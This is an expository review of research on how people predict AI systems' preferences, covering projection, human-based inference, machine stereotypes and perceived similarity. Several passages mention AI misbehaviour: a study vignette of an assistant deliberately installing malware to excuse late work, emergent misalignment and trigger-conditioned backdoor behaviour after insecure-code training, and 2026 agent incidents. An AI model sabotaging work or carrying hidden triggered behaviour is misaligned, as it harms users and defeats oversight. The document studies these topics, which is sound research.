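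The dictator games fit this explanation less well, because the remainder there is about a third of the pot. People may have expected the AI to be slightly more generous than they were, but they overestimated each other's generosity by nearly as much. In the September experiment, participants gave 20.13 tokens in dictator100 and predicted that others would give 23.93, an overestimate of 3.8 tokens. In the January experiment, people predicted that the AI would give 4.4 tokens more than they did. There is therefore little sign of a shared belief about machines in particular.

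One limit of the calculation is that an average of 34 tokens could come from some people who expect machines to keep everything and others who expect them to split the pot equally. Another is that it treats the whole slope as the weight on people's own choices. If part of the slope comes from people's differing images of AI systems, as in the earlier example, the remainder would change too.

### Choosing on behalf of a user

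The results so far support a fairly strong claim about predictions. It is less clear whether they show that people read their own preferences into the AI, because the AI was choosing for somebody else.

Participants knew that the chatbot was acting for a user, but they learned almost nothing about that user. A participant might have reasoned that a good assistant does what its user wants, that most people want roughly what she wants, and that the assistant would therefore give away about as much as she had. She would then be projecting her preferences onto the user rather than the AI. She may think the AI wants only to carry out the user's wishes, or that it wants nothing.

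This could account for the entire effect. For each extra token that people gave away in dictator100, they predicted that other people would give about 0.55 more. Suppose they thought of the user in the same way, and expected the assistant to give 0.63 more tokens for each extra token the user wanted to give. The slope would then be 0.55 × 0.63, or about 0.35, as in the experiment. The 0.63 was chosen to produce this match, so the calculation is not evidence that people reasoned this way. But it does show that we cannot tell from the slope whether people projected their preferences onto the AI or onto the person it serves.

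Companies sell assistants on the promise that they will do what users want, so it is unsurprising that people expect this. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports that the study cannot explain where people's expectations come from. Kevin He, one of the researchers, told the site that marketing and product design may contribute, as may the general habits of humanising objects and projecting onto other people.

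The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to let an AI agent spend her money. She needs to know what the agent will do on her behalf, and participants in the experiment were asked about something very close to that. A rater who wonders why the assistant recommended a therapist is asking about its motives. Participants had little reason to think about the chatbot's motives, because they had read that it "strictly follows the user's instructions".

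Researchers could separate the two kinds of projection by telling participants what the user wants. Suppose participants learn that the user likes to give away 60 tokens. If their own generosity no longer affects their predictions, they were projecting onto the user. If generous participants still expect larger gifts than stingy ones do, they are projecting onto the AI itself.

Some evidence suggests that people think differently about an AI that plays for itself. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three, first against other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude v2. The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the chatbots. Those who picked zero, the number that perfectly logical players would all choose, said they expected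 the chatbots to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Both chatbots actually chose 50. In He and colleagues' version, where the AI played for a user, people predicted that it would choose nearly the same number as they had.

The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this contrast to the AI's role alone. The students always faced the chatbots after the human opponents, so some may have chosen lower numbers because they had had more time to think about the game. Their choices are also only indirect evidence of what they expected, and don't show whether students with different tastes expected different things.

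Nobody seems to have repeated the January 2025 experiment with a current model, or with a question about an AI system's own aims. Asking about those aims would be more informative, because using a newer model would mostly change how accurate people's predictions are.

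## The view that people treat AI as they would an ordinary person

In every problem He and colleagues used, people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. A pull towards the middle of the answer scale may explain some of this, but we would also expect it if people predict an AI system's choices by thinking about what people in general would do.

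On this view, people guess an AI system's preferences from what they think most people prefer. A rater's own preferences affect the guess only by informing their beliefs about other people, and their beliefs about machines don't affect it. A generous rater and a stingy one will therefore make the same guess about an assistant if they agree on how generous most people are.

### Why people would start from what they know about humans

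The best-known explanation comes from the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo. *On seeing human* (2007) names three factors that lead people to see human motives and feelings in nonhuman things. One is that people know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so that knowledge comes to mind first, and they use it when it seems to apply. In *are you looking at me*, a Chicago Booth article about this research, Epley says that a human lens is the only one we have. Small cues such as eyes or a voice can be enough to make people draw on their knowledge of humans.

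The other two factors are motives. People want to predict and control what happens around them, and treating a puzzling object as a person gives them a way to do so. They also want company, so the theory predicts that people who feel cut off from others will anthropomorphise more. A paid rater has the first motive because she has to make sense of the answer. Someone who chats with an assistant every evening because he is lonely has both motives.

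The theory is compatible with people starting either from humans in general or from themselves, because what a person knows about themselves is also knowledge about a human. It therefore supports self-projection about as well as it supports the view in this section.

Older research, known as "computers are social actors", found that people apply social habits to computers even though they know computers aren't human. People still distinguish machines from humans. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants credited AI systems with low to moderate agency and little capacity for experience. People can expect a machine to behave like a person without believing it has a person's mind.

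### Expecting AI to struggle where people struggle

Dreyfuss and Raux report the most detailed experiments in *Human Learning about AI*. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. It failed about as often on the questions people found easy as on those they found hard.

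Participants then estimated the chance that their target had answered a particular question correctly. The target was a randomly chosen person for 222 participants and ChatGPT for 911. When the share of people who failed a question was 10 percentage points higher, participants' estimates of success were 6.7 points lower for the human target and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. The actual drop in ChatGPT's success rate was about zero.

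The slope for ChatGPT was only half as steep, which might mean that people half believed it worked like a person. But participants also thought it was better at maths, with an average estimate of 80% against 64% for the random person. Among the tenth of participants who had the highest opinion of the random person, estimates for that person fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. People may therefore picture ChatGPT as a person who is unusually good at maths, expecting it to find the same questions harder but to do better overall. This comparison is only suggestive, because anyone who gives high estimates to nearly every question will have a shallow slope, but it is a reason not to take "ordinary person" too literally.

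Dreyfuss and Raux also studied what people conclude from a single success or failure. In their model, people assume that the target has one overall level of ability, which makes a failure on an easy question especially informative. Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 70% and 20%. A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees the student get one question wrong. The chance that the student is weak rises to 67% if the question was hard (0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.40)) and to 94% if it was easy (0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.02)).

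This reasoning is sound for students but was mistaken for ChatGPT, which failed easy and hard questions at about the same rate. Participants applied it to ChatGPT anyway, though less strongly than to people. The published slopes imply that a failure on an easy question lowered their confidence in ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, compared with about 11 points for a person. A success on a hard question raised their confidence more than a success on an easy one, by about 13 points for ChatGPT and 16 for a person.

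### Changing how human the AI looks

Another experiment varied how the AI was presented. Participants repeatedly gave maths questions to either a human or an AI, saw whether the answer was right, and finally chose who should handle each type of question. Humans answered 78% of the easy questions correctly and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI answered 66% of each correctly, so the best choice was to use the AI only for hard questions. One group used an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other group, the AI was described as a "black box".

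By the end, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. More of the black-box group also made the best choice (73%, compared with 55%). Each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier, larger sample, participants also overused the black box less, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which questions were hard for people, and they labelled the questions more clearly the second time.

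The field experiment involved Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so when it makes a mistake, it usually gives good advice on the wrong topic. The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents five real exchanges, and Dewey failed in the last two. Half the parents saw mistakes that a person might make. For instance, when asked which car seat to buy, Dewey explained where in the car to install one. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as an answer about brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless.

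Parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more after the strange mistakes than after the more human ones. At the end, 39% of the parents who saw the strange mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. These were only about 6 and 15 people, so the result for actual use is fragile.

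Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that these people reasoned badly. Most users know little about how a given AI works, and predicting its performance from that of humans may be better than learning about every task from scratch. A parent who didn't know how Dewey finds its answers could reasonably have taken the baby food reply as a sign that the system was poor.

### How people generalise from one answer

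In the maths experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux decided in advance which feature of a question people would rely on. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, instead inferred the pattern from the data. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic, and the survey produced 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates.

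For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's beliefs about how it would answer the other. People who saw a model get a question about a sitcom right, for example, did not change their minds about its arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked for pairs that did change people's minds, and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise them. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly distinguished them about 81% of the time. It predicted that people would change their minds after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones, so mistakes seem to affect people's beliefs more.

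The researchers then checked whether these expectations fit eight real models. If b is a person's confidence that the model will get a question right, the person scores b when it does and α(1 − b) when it doesn't. Setting α to 1 suits someone who will use the model whenever it is more likely than not to be right. Setting it to 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure the model is right. GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best when α was 1 and worst when it was 99, because its successes made people too confident about questions it then got wrong.

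The second result is weaker than it sounds. With α at 99, the eight models' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, all lay between 0.379 and 0.392. The confidence levels were also BERT's estimates of what people would think. All 18,972 examples concerned a language model, so they don't show whether people would have generalised in the same way about a person. They do show that people have a fairly regular sense of which abilities go together. Similarly, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely linked even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

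### What the same pattern would look like for goals

All of these experiments are about ability. People expect ChatGPT to find long division harder than addition, but that is little evidence of whether they expect it to be kind. Similar reasoning can be applied to goals, though, by replacing the difficulty of a question with the personal sacrifice a good act requires.

Patience is good evidence that a person cares, because people find it hard. Suppose a caring person would stay friendly while answering the same question for the tenth time in 60% of cases, and an indifferent person in 10%. Someone who starts out thinking the two kinds of person equally likely should, after a tenth friendly answer, put the chance that this person cares at 6/7, or about 86%. An assistant may not find patience hard. If a caring assistant and an indifferent one would each stay friendly 95% of the time, the tenth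 friendly answer is no evidence either way, and a user who concludes from it that the assistant cares has projected a human difficulty onto the assistant.

The short therapist answer could mislead a rater in the opposite direction. When a person writes two sentences to a heartbroken stranger instead of a page, laziness is a plausible explanation. It is less obvious that a language model saves effort by stopping early, although the models Wang and colleagues tested did tend to choose shorter tasks.

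People also assume that good qualities come together. Suppose 70% of kind people, but only 40% of unkind people, would tell a friend an unwelcome truth. A kind answer from a stranger is then a reason to expect frankness too. The same inference could easily fail for an assistant. Wang and colleagues' models, for example, were drawn to distressed messages but avoided unwelcome truths.

Vafa and colleagues' method would work well for testing this view. Raters could estimate how likely an assistant is to tell a user that his business plan is hopeless, read one kind answer it gave to somebody else, and then estimate again. Half of them would be told that a person wrote the answer. If both groups revised their estimates by the same amount, raters would be treating the assistant as they treat people. The researchers could then compare the estimates with what the assistant does.

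### Evidence about motives and values

That experiment does not appear to exist yet, but some studies come close. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (Edwards and Edwards, 2022) found that people inferred a speaker's underlying attitudes from its behaviour whether the speaker was a human or a robot. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, participants considered seven possible causes for the behaviour of a person and of a humanoid robot, and in 46 of 58 comparisons they found the cause equally plausible for both.

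Most of the 12 exceptions involved goals and dispositions, which a rater has to guess. Participants saw good behaviour as more intentional in the human and bad behaviour as more intentional in the robot. If that held for chatbots, a rater would be slower to credit an assistant with concern for the user and quicker to suspect it of protecting itself. However, findings about a robot with a body may not apply to chatbots.

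*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) is the closest test of whether people expect an AI's values to be consistent with one another. In its first study, 720 participants read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software, so that the damage would excuse its late work, or downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do 12 other things, such as saving someone in danger at a risk to itself or breaking the law against an authority's instructions. The items covered six areas of morality, including care, fairness and loyalty.

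After the malicious act, participants expected more bad behaviour and less good behaviour from both the chatbot and the human assistant. Their ratings were also about as consistent across acts for the chatbot as for the human. On a common measure of consistency, where 1 is the maximum, ratings of the six bad acts scored 0.94 for both assistants, and ratings of the six good acts scored 0.86 for the chatbot and 0.87 for the human. People therefore seem to expect a chatbot that sabotages its colleagues to be bad in other ways too, much as they would a person.

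This evidence has gaps. Manoli and colleagues averaged the items into one score for good acts and one for bad acts, so it is unclear how far the effect spread to moral areas that had little to do with sabotage. The high consistency scores may partly reflect the design, since half the participants had read about a saboteur and had reason to rate the assistant poorly on everything. The story also stated the assistant's intention, which raters normally have to guess.

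In the second study, when the assistant had a name, one AI's bad act lowered participants' ratings of "AIs, in general", but one human's bad act did not lower their ratings of "humans, in general". People who treated an AI entirely as an ordinary person would not make this distinction.

### Whether AI values do hang together

Human values may be less consistent than people think. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reviews a long debate about whether character explains behaviour. In some experiments, people became more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they heard a lawnmower. Critics dispute these experiments, but if the findings are right, raters who expect an assistant to be consistently kind are basing that expectation on an overly favourable view of people.

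AI models' answers can shift with the wording of a question, and their moral judgments can also be inconsistent from case to case, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). But *Incoherent Values?* (2026) cites several studies in which a model's character corresponded to stable internal patterns that link many aspects of its behaviour.

The most striking evidence for consistency is a finding called emergent misalignment. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) recounts that Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security holes, and the models began to behave badly in areas unrelated to code. Someone who thought of the model as a person might have predicted this, because a programmer who secretly sabotages software is probably untrustworthy elsewhere. One proposed explanation is that models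 learn a range of human-like characters from their training text, and further training selects among them. Its proponents suggest that reasoning about AI in human terms may therefore be useful. But when the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a certain trigger, the wider bad behaviour also appeared only with the trigger, which few people would expect of a colleague.

### Projection, or a belief about how AI is made

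A rater who predicts that an assistant will act as most people would may be relying on what she knows about humans because she has nothing better. Or she may believe that companies build AI to imitate people, in which case she is applying a stereotype of AI that happens to resemble humans. Her prediction is the same either way. Dreyfuss and Raux mention both explanations for their results, as do He and colleagues for theirs, but neither set of experiments can distinguish between them.

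Asking raters to describe a typical AI system does not settle the question, because a rater who thinks AI systems imitate people will give a typical system the same scores as a typical person, and a regression cannot then separate the two. The black-box experiment is also inconclusive. Removing Morgan's name and logo may have made human knowledge less likely to come to mind, as the three-factor theory predicts, but it may also have led people to think that this AI was not the human-like kind.

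A better test would change what people believe about an AI's origins and keep everything else the same. Researchers could do this without deception, because developers usually train a chatbot in several stages and each group could read about a different one. One group would read that developers first trained the system to predict text written by people. Another would read that they later trained it by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. A third would read nothing about training. All three groups would predict the same chatbot's choices, with a bonus for accuracy, and estimate what the average person would choose.

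The main result would be how closely each person's prediction for the chatbot follows her estimate for the average person, after controlling for her own choice. If people believe that AI imitates humans because of how it is made, the link should be weaker in the group that read about trial and error. If they rely by default on what they know about humans, the link should be about equally strong in all three groups. Comparing average predictions would be less informative, because people who stop comparing the chatbot to humans may not know what to expect instead, and their guesses could vary widely in both directions.

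A weaker link would be fairly good evidence for the category image, unless participants could guess from the text about trial and error what answer the researchers wanted. An unchanged link would be harder to interpret, because participants may have skimmed the text or already known about both stages. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* (Airenti, 2018) defends a third possibility, that people treat a thing as human because they are interacting with it, whatever they believe about its nature. Facts about training might then change what people write in a questionnaire but not how they respond in conversation, so half of each group should chat with the system before making predictions.

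## The view that people rely on an image of what machines are like

On this view, people decide what kind of thing an AI system is, then guess its aims from their image of what such things usually want.

Three images come up repeatedly in the research. Some people picture AI as an impartial calculator that works out the best answer and has no feelings about it. Others picture an assistant that tries to please people, or a cold agent that pursues its own ends and may be dangerous. If an assistant recommends a therapist, a rater with the first image might think it did so because therapy usually works. A rater with the second might think it wanted to be kind, and one with the third might think it wanted to get rid of the user.

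If this view is right, people's predictions should change when they learn that a machine is making the choice, and again when someone describes the machine differently. Raters with opposite tastes should make the same prediction if they share the same image of machines. But an image only helps with questions it bears on. For example, someone who pictures AI as a calculator has no obvious way to guess how much money it would give a stranger.

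### The impartial calculator

The two-thirds guessing game is a good test of this image because players who reason perfectly, and expect the others to do the same, all choose zero. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, 4.2% of the students chose zero against other students, and 15.3% chose it against two chatbots. Of the 11 who chose zero against the chatbots, six explained that they expected the chatbots to reason their way to zero.

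The students did not all share this image. Half of all 72 students chose a lower number against the chatbots than against people, but 38% chose a higher one. The average gap also depends partly on one of the four sessions, in which the students played the human version first and so had little practice. Without that session, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and could be due to chance.

He and colleagues found almost no evidence that participants relied on such an image in their version of the game. On average, participants predicted 48.57 for the AI, which was close to their own average choice (50.65) and almost the same as what participants in the later experiment predicted for other people (48.54).

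To compare the two results, we can estimate what the students expected their opponents to choose. Suppose a student thinks both of her opponents will choose m. To hit the target, her number x has to be two-thirds of the average, (x + 2m)/3, which gives x = 4m/7. The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the chatbots, which implies that they expected people to choose about 51 and the chatbots about 40. This calculation is rough, since many students probably didn't reason so neatly. Still, it suggests that they expected the chatbots to choose numbers about ten lower than people would, whereas He and colleagues' participants expected no difference.

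The results may differ mainly because many of He and colleagues' participants did not see where careful reasoning leads in this game. Someone who would choose 50 herself can believe that a machine reasons perfectly and still expect it to choose 50. Barak and Costa-Gomes recruited students mostly from quantitative subjects, whose own choices were much lower. Those who showed the strongest grasp of the game were more likely to choose zero against the chatbots (36%, compared with 10% of the rest). That difference could be due to chance, and the paper gives the size of the stronger group as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

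The AI's opponents were different too. He and colleagues' AI was choosing for a user who faced other people. A perfect reasoner who knows that people choose about 50 will choose about 34, not zero, so even someone who firmly believes that AI is a calculator had less reason to predict a very low number. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students faced two chatbots at once and could suppose that each would expect the other to reason perfectly. The descriptions of the AI probably matter less, because both suggested that it was capable. Barak and Costa-Gomes called the chatbots "advanced", and He and colleagues called their AI a "powerful decision-making agent".

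Whether the image is accurate depends on the model. Both of the students' chatbots chose 50, and ChatGPT justified its choice by citing the "centipede game", which is a different game. GPT-4o chose 24. A review, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), reports that language models generally come closer than people to the theoretical solution in these guessing games. They do worse than people in some games where players have to coordinate.

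People who see AI as a calculator should also expect it to be utilitarian in moral dilemmas. A utilitarian chooses whatever does the most good overall, even if that means sacrificing one person to save several, and a machine that simply counts lives would do the same. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people do expect this of AI systems that give moral advice, and that they distrust utilitarian advisers. The research consisted of four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in total, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*.

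Self-projection alone doesn't easily explain why people seem to expect the machine to reason in a way they don't trust. It could still be the explanation, because someone can favour a utilitarian choice herself and be wary of an adviser who recommends one.

Research on self-driving cars is less consistent. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) cites earlier findings that participants expected these cars to act in a utilitarian way under all circumstances. But "expected" can mean either "predicted" or "demanded", and the paper cites the findings while discussing responsibility for fatal crashes.

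*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) distinguished what people think self-driving cars should do from what they expect the cars to do. In its first study, 76% of 182 participants thought it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But they expected future cars to be, if anything, less utilitarian than they should be. When thinking about owning a car, people also preferred one that protected its passengers. They may have projected that preference onto the car, or they may have pictured a product that companies design to please buyers, and neither explanation involves seeing the car as an impartial calculator.

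### The obliging assistant

There is less evidence for the second image. Four of the 11 students who chose zero against the chatbots said they expected the chatbots to cooperate. If all three players chose the same number, they would split the £3 prize equally, and these students thought the chatbots would aim for that. The game gives players no reason to cooperate, because cooperation doesn't make the prize bigger. The students may therefore have already thought of chatbots as cooperative before they played.

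Participants studied by He and colleagues showed no such expectation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate. They predicted that the AI would cooperate 51% of the time, while participants in the later experiment predicted 56% for other people.

These results need not conflict, because an assistant can be obliging to different people. The students were playing against the chatbots, so an obliging chatbot would share the prize with them. The chatbot in He and colleagues' study was acting for a user and could help that user most by defecting, which GPT-4o did about 90% of the time. A person who pictures AI as an obliging assistant therefore still has to decide whom it is trying to please before predicting what it will do. A rater has the same problem with the therapist answer, which could have been meant to please the user or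 the company.

A chatbot's tone can also affect which image people use. PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment with warm and competent chatbots. Participants tended to find the warm one more trustworthy when little was at stake, and took its warmth as a sign of good intentions. When the stakes were high, they credited the competent one with more moral agency and capacity for emotion, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. People may therefore picture a chatbot as a kind assistant or a careful calculator depending on its tone and the stakes.

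### The cold or threatening agent

The third image predates the technology. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues point out in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) that the word "robot" first appeared in a play in which robots rebelled against humanity.

Many Americans see AI as a threat. For *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 3,500 US adults in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. They found that 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. According to Pauketat and colleagues, 48% of American adults in 2023 agreed that AI is a likely cause of human extinction.

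Figures like these measure fear more directly than beliefs about what AI wants. Someone who says that AI may harm future generations could be thinking of employers who replace their staff with it or criminals who use it, without believing that AI has aims of its own. Even people who expect AI to act against humans may be thinking of some future system rather than the assistant whose answers they are rating.

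### Agency and experience

Psychologists often sort the mental abilities that people see in others into two kinds. Agency covers making plans and carrying them out, while experience covers sensations and emotions. People who picture a machine as a calculator or a cold agent see it as having agency but little experience.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* measured how much agency and experience people attribute to 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, a chicken and an adult human. Each of the 975 participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of them. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how capable each one was of making plans and exercising self-control (agency) and of feeling pain and pleasure (experience).

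The AI systems' average agency scores ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. The systems' experience scores were lower, from 5 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie, while an adult human scored 97.

The three chatbots in the study (ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa) had similar agency scores, slightly below that of Tesla's self-driving car. They differed more on experience. Participants thought that Replika, a companion chatbot, could feel somewhat more than ChatGPT, which they rated about the same as a rock.

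Participants did not have a single image of robots. They rated Jennie lowest in agency and highest in experience of all the AI systems, and the humanoid robot Sophia near the top on both. They thought the self-driving car could do right or wrong to about the same degree as a chimpanzee, and more than any other AI system in the study.

These scores fit the idea that people picture most AI systems as able to plan a little and feel almost nothing, but they don't show what people think the systems are planning. Cicero scored highest on agency, but someone who knew only that score could not guess whether it would lie to an ally. The ratings also partly reflect the descriptions participants read, as well as what they already believed. Cicero's description, for example, said that it can "negotiate, cooperate, and use deceptive strategies".

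### Changing the description

Experiments that vary how an AI system is presented are a better test, because they show whether the image itself has an effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines by explaining that they work by predicting the next word. Another presented them as tools for jobs such as summarising text, and the third as companions that might connect with their users. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

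People who saw the companion video rated language models' mental capacities at 2.76 on average, while everyone else rated them at 2.40. The video raised ratings of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15 and of cognitive ones from 4.47 to 5.00, but barely changed ratings of physical ones such as tiredness. It also raised ratings of capacities it had not mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not change people's beliefs about mental capacities, perhaps because most people already thought of language models as machines or tools.

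In a follow-up, 604 people also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong or self-contradictory. The companion video raised the ratings again but did not affect how often people agreed with Theta. People who had seen the machine video relied on Theta less when it contradicted itself. Trust in a factual answer depends mainly on how capable the system seems, so people might still rely on their image of machines when guessing a system's aims.

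Pauketat and colleagues changed the description more drastically. In four experiments, 2,702 people read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, Corion enjoyed the breeze. Other participants read that Corion could not do these things.

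The table shows the effects in the first two experiments, which had about 250 participants each. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| What participants rated | Effect of describing Corion as autonomous | Effect of describing Corion as sentient |
|---|---|---|
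| Corion's mind in general | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Corion's sentience | 1.30 | (directly described) |
| Corion's autonomy | (directly described) | 1.64 |
| Whether AI deserves good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24* |
| Whether fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Whether AI is harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for banning advanced AI | 0.12* | 0.30 |

The descriptions strongly affected how much of a mind people thought Corion had, but had a much smaller effect on how harmful they thought AI was. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the effect of 1.47 on mind ratings means that a random person who read about the autonomous Corion would rate it higher than a random person from the other group about 85% of the time. For the effect of 0.28 on perceived harm, the figure is only 58%. In the two larger experiments that followed, autonomy still made AI seem slightly more harmful, but sentience did not.

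People who read only that Corion was autonomous also concluded that it could feel, and people who read only that it could feel concluded that it was autonomous. We would expect this if they filled in the missing details from an image of what machines are like, but we would equally expect it if they used what they know about people, who can both feel and decide things for themselves.

Another experiment suggests that people may link intelligence with good character. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* found that describing an AI as highly intelligent made people expect it to be more moral. This goes against the image of AI as a cold agent, which should seem more worrying the cleverer it is.

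### What could still be projection

The videos and the Corion stories have effects that people's own preferences cannot easily explain. The researchers assigned participants at random, so those who watched the companion video should have had about the same preferences, on average, as the other participants.

Random assignment doesn't rule out projection, however, because a description might change how much people project, perhaps because a companion seems more like them than a tool does. Suppose one rater would give a stranger 60 tokens and another would give 10, and both think that tools give 25. If they read that an AI is a tool, they both predict 25. If they read that it is a companion, they each predict the amount they would give instead. The average prediction rises from 25 to 35, which makes it look as if people picture companions as generous, even though neither rater does.

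To detect projection, researchers would have to ask participants what they themselves would choose. Chen and colleagues, Pauketat and colleagues and *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* recorded how people picture AI, but not what those people would want in the AI's place. The study by He and colleagues recorded what participants would want without recording how they pictured AI.

Most of this research also collects only ratings. A rater can believe that an assistant is intelligent, autonomous and unable to feel without having any idea which of two answers it would prefer. The guessing game is one of the few cases where people had to act on their image of AI with money at stake. Even there, the evidence of what the students expected comes from their choices and the reasons they gave afterwards, not from predictions of the chatbots' numbers. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that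 people have images of AI and that a short text or video can change them, but much weaker evidence that people use those images to predict what a particular system will choose.

### How quickly the image can change

Some of these images seem to change within a few years or even months. Anthis and colleagues found that Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. Chen and colleagues, however, found that ratings of language models' cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between November 2024 and August 2025. They suggest this may be because people had become more familiar with the technology. Among participants who had seen the companion or tool video, those who had just used Theta also gave lower ratings than those who had not.

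Neither study can show the effect of the AI agent incidents disclosed between July and September 2026, because both collected their data earlier. Manoli and colleagues found that one named AI's bad act lowered people's ratings of AIs in general, which is a reason to expect the incidents to move people somewhat towards the threatening image. The finding does not show how large or lasting the change would be.

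Repeating the 2023 survey questions could show whether people have become more afraid. To find out whether their image of AI systems' aims has changed, researchers would also have to ask what people expect an ordinary assistant to do when its user's wishes conflict with a goal of its own.

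## The view that perceived similarity decides between self and stereotype

In *Inside the mind reader's tool kit* (2004), the psychologist Daniel Ames argued that observers facing ambiguous behaviour start with a general sense of how similar the other person is to them. In his account, the more similar the other person seems, the more observers project and the less they stereotype.

Applied to AI systems, the rule means that two raters with the same tastes and the same stereotype of machines could still interpret the therapist answer differently. One notices that the assistant shares her dry humour, so she asks herself what she would have meant by those two sentences. The other finds the assistant alien, so she relies on the stereotype that machines follow rules and concludes that the assistant was following one.

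Projecting more onto a similar target can be good reasoning. In the earlier example, a rater thought there was an even chance that the assistant chooses as a random person would, so her own choice should have shifted her prediction by about 17 percentage points. If she learns something that raises that chance to 80%, the right shift is about 27 points. The larger shift is justified only if what she learned is relevant to the preference she is guessing. Ames's rule concerns a general sense of similarity, which could come from something irrelevant to that preference, such as a shared taste in jokes.

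### Ames's own evidence

In his first study, Ames gave 74 students three short stories and asked them to infer the characters' thoughts and wishes. He calculated how heavily the students' guesses relied on their own views and on their stereotypes, and compared these weights with how similar the students felt to the person in the story. The more similar they felt, the more they tended to project their own views (a correlation of 0.23) and the less they tended to stereotype (−0.18).

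Both correlations have the predicted sign but are small. Perceived similarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in projection and 3% in stereotyping. If we count each student once, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with projection runs from roughly 0 to 0.44. The interval for stereotyping runs from −0.39 to 0.05, so that correlation could be due to chance.

These figures also can't show whether students judged themselves similar to the person before or after assuming that the person thinks as they do. A student may first assume that the person in the story thinks as she does, then decide that they are alike.

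An experiment that changes perceived similarity can avoid this problem. Ames tried this in his second study, with 102 students, but the two groups' average similarity ratings were 2.4 and 2.1. A gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if the manipulation had no effect. Assuming the groups were equal in size, the gap is about a third of a standard deviation.

That is a weak test of the model. If similarity and projection correlate at 0.23, raising similarity by a third of a standard deviation should raise projection by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Detecting such a small change reliably would take about 2,500 people in each group. The true correlation may be higher than 0.23, since students' ratings capture only roughly how similar they feel. Even so, if two groups of about 50 differed clearly in projection, something besides the small change in similarity would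 probably be contributing.

*Effects of students' perceived similarity on shifts in strategies for inferring disabled people's mental states* (Fujimura, 2020), a Japanese report, describes an experiment by Ames in which some students wrote down ways they resembled the target and others wrote down ways they differed. Those who listed similarities projected, while those who listed differences stereotyped. But listing similarities requires a student to think about herself, so her own preferences may come to mind first when she guesses the target's, whether or not she feels any closer to him.

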